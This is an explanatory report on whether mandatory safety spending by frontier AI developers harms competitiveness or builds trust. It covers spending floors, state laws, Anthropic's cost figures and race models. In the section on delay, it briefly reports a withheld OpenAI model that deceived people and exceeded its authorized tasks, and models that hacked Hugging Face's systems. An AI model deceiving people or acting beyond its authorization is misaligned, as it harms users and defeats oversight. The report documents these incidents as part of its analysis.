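# Mandatory safety spending by AI developers: effects on competitiveness and on public trust

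## What mandatory safety spending means and what is claimed for it

Mandatory safety spending is money, staff time or computing power that a law requires an AI developer to devote to making its systems safe. The debate mostly concerns frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting trained parameters from theft, and doing basic research on why models behave as they do. Much of it needs the same chips and engineers as capability research, the work of making models more able. A law that demands more safety work therefore reduces profits for the developer's owners, raises prices for its customers, or delays the next model.

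Opponents of such laws argue that the cost puts developers at a disadvantage to rivals, usually foreign ones, that the law does not cover. Supporters argue that the spending builds public trust, which later increases the use of AI.

### Spending floors and safety duties

One way a law can require safety spending is to set a spending floor, a minimum share of a developer's budget or of its compute (the computing power used to train, study and run models). For example, *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 proposal from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, would have American developers devote perhaps 25 percent of their compute to safety research and publish the results.

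A safety duty requires a developer to carry out a task at its own expense, without setting how much it must spend. Illinois enacted one in July 2026. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the state's AI safety law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the developer pays the auditor and may not tie the fee to the result. It mentions no minimum fee.

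A spending floor is easy to write but hard to enforce, because somebody has to decide what counts as safety research, and the AI Futures Project concedes that most research will probably mix safety with capability. A developer could meet the floor by relabelling work it already planned to do. Under a safety duty, an official can at least check whether a required audit took place, but the developer can still buy a cheap, shallow one. Low spending under a duty may therefore mean that the task is inexpensive or that nobody is doing it properly.

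### Why a developer left alone may spend too little

If an AI system helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, and the developer bears little unless a court decides otherwise. Economists call such a loss an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction. Suppose $100 million of testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by two percentage points. The expected saving is $200 million, so the testing is worthwhile for society. But if the developer would have to pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected saving is $20 million, and a developer that looks only to profit would skip the testing.

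Bankruptcy widens the gap, because once a company is bankrupt, further damage costs its owners nothing. The Illinois law and its counterparts in California and New York define a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Their heaviest duties start at $500 million of yearly revenue, and a company near that threshold could not cover $1 billion of damage with a full year's revenue. Illinois governor JB Pritzker made the political version of this argument at the signing, when he warned about letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", as quoted by the Daily Herald.

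Buyers could correct some of this by paying more for safer models, if they could identify them. In a September 2026 letter to the leaders of the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signers complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what frontier models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. The signatories are campaigning for binding rules and have a strong incentive to emphasize the problem, but earlier work by prominent AI researchers supports them on this point. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that the tests available then could sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but could not reliably rule one out. A developer that doubles its testing budget may therefore end up with a product that looks to customers much like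 its rival's.

Alignment means getting a model to do what people intend, and an alignment tax is any extra burden this imposes. Around the start of 2023, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that companies in a highly competitive market cannot sustain large alignment taxes unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. Leike warned that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways.

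Some safety work makes a product more attractive to customers, so no law is needed to make companies do it. For example, most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, over untuned models of similar size. The shortfall in safety spending should be largest for work that customers never notice, such as security against theft or tests for rare disasters.

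### Fixed and per-unit costs, money and time

How much a rule harms a developer depends on the kind of cost it imposes as well as the total. Some costs are fixed, meaning the developer pays them once, or once a year, however much it sells. Leike judged that most of the cost of developing InstructGPT was fixed, and that aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar effort. Fixed costs burden small firms most. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take 1 percent of a year's revenue at a company with annual revenue of $500 million, and 0.01 percent at one with $50 billion.

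Other costs recur with every answer. Leike proposed measuring them by the extra compute a safer model needs to match the quality of the less safe one. If the safer model must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. These costs grow with sales and push up prices. He thought even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive, because customers who rent a model over the internet can easily switch suppliers.

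Safety requirements can also delay models, which is a separate loss from the money spent. According to Leike, OpenAI's alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, and later models needed about three because the team could reuse its code and data. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to distinguish lost money from lost time, based on where the extra safety compute comes from. If a developer diverts compute from serving customers, it sells less service but still releases its next models on schedule. Taking the compute from capability research lets it keep serving customers for now but delays every later model. A rule can also cause delay with little direct expense, for instance by making a finished model wait for approval.

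### The call for one third

In a paper first released in October 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues called on major tech companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. For comparison, they cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety.

The fraction is less exact than it sounds. Publications are a poor stand-in for budgets. The paper justifies the figure by the size of the risks and shows no calculation behind it. It also does not define the budget, and a third of researchers' payroll is a very different sum from a third of a company's spending on training runs.

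It was also an appeal, with no legal mandate for the one-third share. The safety duties that the paper asked governments to mandate were incident reporting, registration of frontier systems, deep access for outside auditors, and risk assessments in which the developer carries the burden of proof. OpenAI had made a similar voluntary commitment in 2023, as Gan recounts, pledging 20 percent of the compute it had secured to research on aligning superintelligent systems.

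Insurance Journal reported that some companies responded to calls for regulation at the time by citing high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, said it was ridiculous to claim that regulation stifles innovation. "There are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies," he said. His criticism was fair in 2023, but it is not evidence of what the rules would cost.

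### What the law requires in December 2026

In the United States only one state's frontier law is fully in operation. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final text of the state's RAISE Act in March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three state laws cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and all three require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The comparison by Latham & Watkins shows where they part:

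| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration, 1 January 2028 for framework and audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

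The fines are small for companies of this size. The largest is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold.

None of the duties in that comparison requires developers to devote a fixed share of their budget or compute to safety. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) refers to due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, and an analysis for the California Assembly described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach". California added two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. They regulate who may carry out an audit but, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes, do not require any developer to get one.

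CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that runs to June 2026, found that the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying Code of Practice cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. The core duties are still familiar, requiring developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. CSIS lists no spending floor among these duties. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, wrote in September that the EU had just agreed to reduce its requirements. China also regulates generative AI, and Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts its regulation among the frontier rules already in place. The comparisons by CSIS and Latham & Watkins do not cover China.

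The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) describes three serious proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE draft would also let officials limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". This would cap capability work rather than require a minimum amount of safety work, though it could free compute for safety.

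Even without a statute, developers cannot release whatever they like. In August 2026, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reported that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. Developers may already be losing time as a result.

The administration's public policy relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The reported terms set aside no money or compute for safety research. The accord has no penalties, and NDTV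 Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) noted that it does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. At a follow-up meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

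Spending under the accord is not mandatory safety spending, because no law compels it. But it lowers the cost attributable to a later law, which is only what the law adds to what developers would have spent anyway. A company that hires an outside auditor in December 2026 has already begun to pay for much of what Illinois will require in 2028.

### The competitiveness claim

In its strongest form, the claim is that a law that restricts some developers more than a rival would make their models more expensive, less capable or later to come out. Customers would then leave, since switching is easy, and lower revenue would leave less money for the next model. Developers also use their current models to build the next ones, so a delay of a few months could grow into a lasting gap. If the market passed to a rival that spends less on safety, the world might end up with more dangerous AI than it would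 have had without the law.

Trump has made the claim most bluntly. After several AI company leaders had called for a slower pace, he wrote on 14 September 2026 that regulation, "if strongly implemented", would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). His administration had made a milder version of the claim when it said its December 2025 order against state AI laws was necessary to keep pace with China, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman who favours safety rules, told Saxena in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that competition with China is the argument he hears against such rules.

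Bankruptcy and falling behind China are separate predictions. Mandatory safety spending could bankrupt a developer only if the costs were large relative to its revenue, but a modest delay could be enough to erase a short lead over China.

Evidence that compliance changes neither prices nor release dates would count against the claim, as would evidence that developers under strict rules had kept their market share and technical position for several years against rivals under looser rules. Illinois's duties apply to any developer above the thresholds that deploys a frontier model in the state, so a foreign company that sells there must meet the same requirements, and any competitive disadvantage has to arise in other markets. The AI Futures Project also says that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models by copying their outputs or stealing their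 methods. If that is right, a month's delay for American developers would shorten their lead by less than a month.

A developer's support for regulation is weak evidence either way. OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 for mandatory testing, incident reporting and alignment checks before release, for itself and its competitors. Stanciuc remarked that companies that ask for regulation usually want a particular kind. A large developer can welcome a fixed cost that hurts its smaller competitors more.

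### The trust claim

The trust claim is that mandatory safety spending makes buyers more willing to use AI. Buyers who cannot judge safety treat careful and careless developers alike, and the cautious ones, such as hospitals and banks, hesitate to buy from either. A law with inspectors and penalties gives them a basis for trust, because a company cannot quietly drop a legal duty as it can a promise. The required work also prevents some accidents, including some that would scare customers away from the whole industry. People then use AI more and for more important tasks, and the added sales repay the cost.

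CSIS makes part of this case when it argues that a federal law built on the states' experience could increase trust in American technology around the world. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the White House accord commits its signatories to developing AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said its controls should give people more confidence. But the accord is voluntary, and if its controls reassured people as well as a law would, that would count against the need for a law. These statements are also only about trust, while the claim depends on greater trust leading to greater use.

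Each step could fail independently. Trust might rise no faster in places that adopt safety rules than in similar places that do not. Trust might rise without any increase in use. Use might also grow quickly without such rules. Saxena reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September 2026 that more than a billion people regularly use the company's products, and OpenAI reached that number without a federal frontier law. This does not disprove the claim, because asking a chatbot for a recipe takes less trust than letting it manage a patient's medication, and nobody knows how many people would use AI under stricter rules.

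If one country's law makes people more comfortable with AI in general, even a real gain in trust could bring customers to less restricted rivals that paid nothing for it. To make up for what the rule costs developers, it has to increase trust in those developers specifically.

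## What safety work costs AI developers now

The most detailed public figure for safety spending at a frontier developer covers one company for one week. Anthropic published it in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which was meant to show outsiders how quickly AI is building AI. About 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, and the share was 12 percent in research led by AI (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters).

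According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the week ran from 13 to 20 July, and safety work included alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation tests. Gan adds that the figure is based on best-effort labels. One week is a short sample because the company's compute use can change sharply when a big training run starts or ends.

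Anthropic's figure of 6 to 12 percent is a share of its research compute, which leaves out the chips that serve customers, and most of the work on its list is research that involves no monitoring. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, inaccurately described the figure as the share of all the company's computing resources that went toward "safety monitoring".

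Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. If such dual-purpose work took up another 10 percent of research compute, Anthropic could reclassify it and report 16 percent for safety instead of 6 without running any new experiments. It had little reason to do that in a voluntary disclosure, but a spending floor would give it one. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also propose counting doubtful cases as capability work, because they consider it worse to miss capability work than to overcount it.

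A developer can also make a serious safety effort while devoting only a small share of its compute to it. Infobae reports that Anthropic made this caveat, noting that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. A researcher who spends a month studying a model's internal activations may use few chips, but the company still pays a month's salary.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

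Anthropic made its accounts public on 26 October 2026 in a registration statement, which companies must publish before selling shares in the United States. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks this down into $2.38 billion for serving paying customers, at most $640 million for free access to Claude, and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Serving paying customers took up at most 27 percent of the spending, down from 44 percent a year earlier.

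This breakdown has no category for safety. Gan quotes Anthropic's statement that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Safety's share of the total therefore has to be estimated, by multiplying the 6 percent by an estimate of research's share. If all the compute not used for paying customers went to research, safety's share would be 6 percent of 73 percent, or about 4.4 percent. Excluding free users as well lowers it to 4.0 percent. The true figure could be lower still, because "internal use" presumably includes plenty of ordinary office work.

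The same 6 percent of research compute would also be a different share of total compute at a company that devotes more or less of its compute to research. Gan cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If a developer kept safety at 6 percent of research compute through such a shift, safety would fall from 4.5 to 3 percent of its total compute without any change in its researchers' priorities.

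These shares probably miss part of what developers spend on safety in daily operation. Developers run classifiers, smaller models that screen customers' requests and the answers for dangerous content, and this work is more a part of serving customers than of research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to publish audited compute accounts with a separate entry for classifiers. Their sample account gives 4 percent of all compute to classifiers and another 4 percent to research unrelated to capabilities. These figures are illustrative, but if the real ones were similar, counting only safety research would miss half the safety compute.

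### What a floor would cost Anthropic

Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. A safety spending floor of 5 percent of that sum would be $278 million. A floor of 25 percent, the share the AI Futures Project suggested, would be $1.39 billion, equal to Anthropic's compute bill in the same quarter of 2025.

At 4.4 percent, current safety work costs about $244 million. The smaller floor would require only $34 million more, and the larger one about $1.15 billion more. These estimates apply a share from one week in July to the preceding quarter, so the smaller increase in particular could easily be zero or several times $34 million.

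The base matters as much as the percentage. In the table, research compute is 73 percent of the total, and the research budget is research compute plus an assumed $1 billion for salaries and other costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter and an operating profit of close to $1 billion, which puts total operating costs at about $10.6 billion.

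| Base | Amount in the quarter | 5 percent floor | 25 percent floor | Present safety compute as a share of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.06 billion | $203 million | $1.01 billion | 6.0% |
| Research budget | $5.06 billion | $253 million | $1.26 billion | 4.8% |
| All compute | $5.56 billion | $278 million | $1.39 billion | 4.4% |
| All operating costs | $10.6 billion | $530 million | $2.65 billion | 2.3% |

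Anthropic already meets a 5 percent floor on research compute and falls just short of one on all compute. It meets a 5 percent floor on the research budget only if salaries count. Including them raises the safety share from 4.8 to 6.8 percent, if safety researchers and their support cost $100 million of the assumed $1 billion. On these assumptions, the proposal to spend a third of research budgets on safety would require about $1.7 billion a quarter.

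Gan notes that Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips, so a new floor would at first reallocate existing chips more than it would raise total compute spending. Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that average rate, moving $34 million of compute away from customers would forgo about $230 million in sales, or 2 percent of the quarter's revenue. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since Anthropic says that demand exceeds its available compute, and it could drop the least valuable uses first or raise prices.

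The 25 percent floor could hardly be met by taking compute from customers. They use about $1.5 billion of compute per quarter, and the floor would require an extra $1.15 billion, about 75 percent of that. Taking the same amount from the rest of research would shrink that work by about 30 percent. A floor this high would mainly limit the speed of capability research, whatever its wording. This is even more true of the plan by Larsen and Dean, which would cut capability research from 64 to 19 percent of compute in their sample account. Most of the freed compute would go to customers, and safety research would rise only to 11 percent.

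If Anthropic had bought the extra compute instead of reallocating it, the 25 percent floor would have turned its first quarterly operating profit into a small loss, but would not have threatened its survival. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that the company has $131 billion on hand, enough to pay $1.15 billion a quarter for 28 years. But Anthropic has also signed compute deals worth roughly $800 billion, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* points out that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup them. Still, the floor looks small compared with those deals, and these accounts do not support President Trump's prediction of bankruptcy.

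Anthropic is an unusual case, however. It presents itself as a safety-first company, so its rivals may spend a smaller share on safety and would then need a larger increase to meet a required minimum. It also became profitable only very recently. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion on compute out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, on revenue of less than $4.6 billion. A rule reserving 25 percent of compute spending for safety would have required $1.83 billion that year, or 40 percent of revenue. A younger developer in that position today would have to raise the money from investors.

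### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute for safety research was close to a voluntary spending floor, and it went badly. The company was to provide the compute over four years to a new Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. These sources were anonymous and some may have had a grievance, but their accounts are consistent with Leike's complaint.

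Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, it would have delivered less than the headline suggested. The promise covered a fifth of the compute the company had secured by mid-2023, and that amount stayed fixed while the company's total grew. If the total doubled every year, the promised compute would be only 2.5 percent of it by mid-2026. The promise also ran over four years without a schedule, so OpenAI could have used almost none of the promised compute in the first year and still claimed to be on track.

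A law could fix most of this by setting a yearly percentage, defining what it is a percentage of, and requiring an auditor. Competition for chips within a company would be harder to fix. When a product launch and a safety experiment need the same machines in the same week, the launch has an advantage because customers are waiting for it. A statutory minimum would strengthen the safety team's claim to the machines, provided that someone checks often enough to notice when the team doesn't get them.

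### Counting people and papers

Headcounts are easier to get than compute figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 people at the company were working on the risks of artificial general intelligence, down from about 30. That count leaves out people who worked on computer security, product misuse or content filters. All of them would probably count as safety staff under a law that required safety spending, and a developer that wanted to look careful could include its lawyers as well.

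Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 more on policy and other non-technical work. These totals help show whether the field is growing, but they are a poor measure of cost, because a senior researcher at a frontier developer may earn many times as much as one at a university and use far more compute.

AI agents are making headcounts even less informative about safety work. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Their work adds to compute spending but not to payroll. Safety's share was twice as high in AI-led research as in research overall, so a headcount at Anthropic might miss a growing part of the safety effort.

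Publication counts have a different bias. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022. Most of those articles came from universities, which do not train frontier models. For companies, safety could be a much larger share of their papers than of their work, because a developer gains goodwill by publishing safety results but loses an advantage by publishing a better training method.

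### What safety duties cost

The best-known official estimate of what a safety law would cost is the European Commission's 2021 assessment of its proposed AI Act, but it covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than the products at issue here. For an average system costing about €170,000, the Commission estimated €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying compliance, or 5 to 9 percent of the price in total.

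Critics reached much higher estimates from the same evidence. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, warned that a small business could face up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk system. Most of that was for building a quality management system, the internal procedures a manufacturer uses to control its products. CEPS, the research institute that had helped prepare the Commission's figures, replied that many firms already had such a system and that the estimate applied only to those starting from nothing. The dispute was over what companies would have done anyway, which is also uncertain in every estimate for frontier developers.

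The European Parliament and the member states added the duties for general-purpose models during later negotiations, so the 2021 assessment has no figure for them. Scaling up its existing figures would make no sense, because five percent of the price of a recruitment tool is unrelated to the cost of testing a model that took billions of dollars to develop.

The cost of California's SB 53 is also hard to estimate, because the state's fiscal analyses of bills cover costs to public agencies rather than to developers. But the law's duties are largely writing, publishing and reporting, which mostly take staff time. If a large developer employed 100 people full time on compliance at $500,000 each per year, surely a generous allowance, the cost would be $50 million a year. That is $12.5 million a quarter, or about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's quarterly compute bill.

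Running tests also costs little compared with training. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran AI agents through 21,730 trials, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. Stanford University's AI Index put the compute for training GPT-4, a 2023 model, at about $78 million, roughly 2,000 times as much. This comparison understates the cost of safety testing, because those trials measured ordinary abilities with automatic scoring, while a serious test for dangerous biological knowledge may need paid experts, laboratory work and weeks of attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Even so, spending $100 million a year on testing, 2,500 times the cost of those trials, would add less than half a percent to a compute bill like Anthropic's.

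The direct cost of testing, reporting and auditing is therefore close to negligible for the largest developers, so a safety duty could affect their competitiveness only in some other way.

### The cost of delay

Safety work can delay model releases. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported at the end of September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

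A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for a new model. Part of that wait was ordinary quality control, since few businesses want an agent that lies about its work or goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI might have held back the earlier model even without a safety policy.

OpenAI's accounts are not public, but Anthropic's can be used to estimate the cost of delaying a new model by a month. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or $5.6 billion a month. If the new model would have raised sales by 10 percent, which is a guess, a month's delay would lose $560 million in revenue. In the first half of the year, Anthropic kept 66 percent of its revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, the loss would be about $370 million, more than a 5 percent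 floor on all compute would cost in a quarter. A company already short of compute could not serve that many more customers, and would gain from the new model mainly by charging more.

Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of how a weaker product affects revenue. Revenue grew 45 percent, after more than doubling in the previous quarter. thezvi links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were worse in practice than rivals', and mentions claims that the season also contributed. No one has shown that a safety rule caused the slowdown, but it suggests that customers respond to a gap in quality within months.

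A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales, but it can still use the model internally to build the next one, so it doesn't necessarily lose technical ground. Postponing training, by contrast, delays every later model that depends on the result. Anthropic has done both. Gan quotes its registration statement on delayed releases and restricted early access, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* reports that the company also delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

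Some safety costs are even less visible in a company's accounts. When a critic questioned Anthropic's commitment to safety, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed decisions the company had made, including aggressively filtering biological content, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. Most of that cost is lost sales, so almost none of it would appear in an audit of safety spending.

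No statute required OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. A statute requiring the same alignment tests and pass mark would not have added to the delay, but it would have held back any competitor willing to release a model that failed them.

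## Models of racing developers when only some must spend on safety

Economists use race models to study how a developer's competitors would respond to a safety rule, since the developer's accounts can show only what the rule costs it. The players are developers or countries, each with limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Speed raises a player's chance of winning a prize, such as market leadership, while safety lowers the chance of a disaster that usually hurts everyone. The economist then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own.

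Nobody has data on past races to advanced AI, so modellers choose most of the parameter values themselves. The models are therefore useful mainly for showing which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability, both teams know it, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2, where the runner-up could not overtake it even with no safety. The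 chance of a disaster is then 80 percent.

If a law in this example requires only the leader to keep its safety at 0.5, the runner-up wins the race with a level just under 0.3, and the chance of a disaster falls slightly, to about 70 percent. If the law binds both teams, the runner-up cannot go below 0.5, so the leader can raise its own level to 0.7 and still win. The chance of a disaster then falls to 30 percent.

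These results depend on two strong assumptions, that each increase in safety reduces speed by an equal amount and that coming second is worth nothing. *Racing to the precipice* also found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger can also increase when teams know more about each other's progress.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race over many rounds. In each round, a company either follows safety procedures or skips them, which makes it faster but risks a setback. Companies copy the strategies that earn most, and the model tracks which behaviour spreads. When dominance of the market is only a few rounds away, the prize outweighs everything else, and companies that ignore safety win. In a long race, the income from each round matters more, so companies lose more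 from a setback and have their own reason to be careful. Regulation helps only where the most profitable choice for a company is worse for society. In some long races, society would gain from more risk-taking.

Experimenters have since had people play a two-company game of this kind. In the version described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe step moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company ahead at the end wins the prize. Unsafe steps raise the chance of a setback that wipes out all the company's earnings. A company required to play safe throughout would lose the prize to any rival that took a single unsafe step.

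*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) concludes that fear of falling behind, reactions to the opponent and habits formed early in the race all contributed to participants' unsafe choices, which a taste for risk does not fully explain. People playing a short game are a poor model of a company with lawyers and a board, but the finding is consistent with the concern that one careless developer makes others careless.

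### A floor on one lab of two

A simpler, purely illustrative example shows the size of the handicap more clearly. Two equal labs each spend 5 percent of their resources on safety, close to the 4.4 percent of compute estimated for Anthropic. Each lab's chance of winning is proportional to its remaining resources raised to a power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) use a contest of the same form in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*.

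Suppose a law now makes one lab spend 25 percent on safety. That lab has 75 units left for the race, and its rival has 95. If the power is 1, the regulated lab's chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 75 ÷ (75 + 95), or 44 percent. If the power is 4, its chance falls to 0.75⁴ ÷ (0.75⁴ + 0.95⁴), or 28 percent. The table gives the regulated lab's chance of winning in several cases.

| Power | Equal labs, rival stays at 5 percent | Equal labs, rival moves to 15 percent | Bound lab has twice the rival's resources | Equal labs, both at 25 percent |
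|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% | 48% | 56%, down from 59% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 47% | 61%, down from 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 38% | 44% | 71%, down from 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 28% | 38% | 86%, down from 94% | 50% |

When the power is high, a small advantage in resources nearly decides the race. A spending floor that applies to only one lab then greatly reduces that lab's chance of winning if it was level with its rival, but a lab with a big lead remains the favourite. Whatever the power, the lab under the floor could restore its original odds by finding 27 percent more resources. Applying the floor to both labs would also restore the odds, without either lab needing more resources.

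The handicap shrinks if the rival copies some of the bound lab's safety work, perhaps because customers start asking for it, or if safety work improves the product. If half of the extra safety spending helped capability as much as ordinary research does, the bound lab's chance of winning would be 47 percent with a power of 1 and 39 percent with a power of 4.

The example also assumes that the extra safety spending is taken from capability research, though it could come from elsewhere in the budget. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a lab that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. The lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the lab had to put at least 25 percent of its compute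 into safety and took the increase entirely from research, this period would be three months longer by Gan's formula. The delay is fairly short because compute keeps growing and extra research compute has diminishing returns.

A year's head start in that model multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a three-month head start multiplies them by about 1.25. In a two-lab race, the delayed lab would have a 44 percent chance of winning, the same as in the example with a power of 1. If customers gave up the compute instead, the lab would not be delayed. Gan's single-lab model addresses whether the lab or its customers should give up the compute.

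Nobody has measured the power. Gan's figure of 2.5 is the value that makes the model's labs choose to spend half their compute on research. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that being first may not confer much advantage. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research and wait until the market and the regulations are clearer. The race may also have no finish line, in which case a lab that loses one round can compete in the next.

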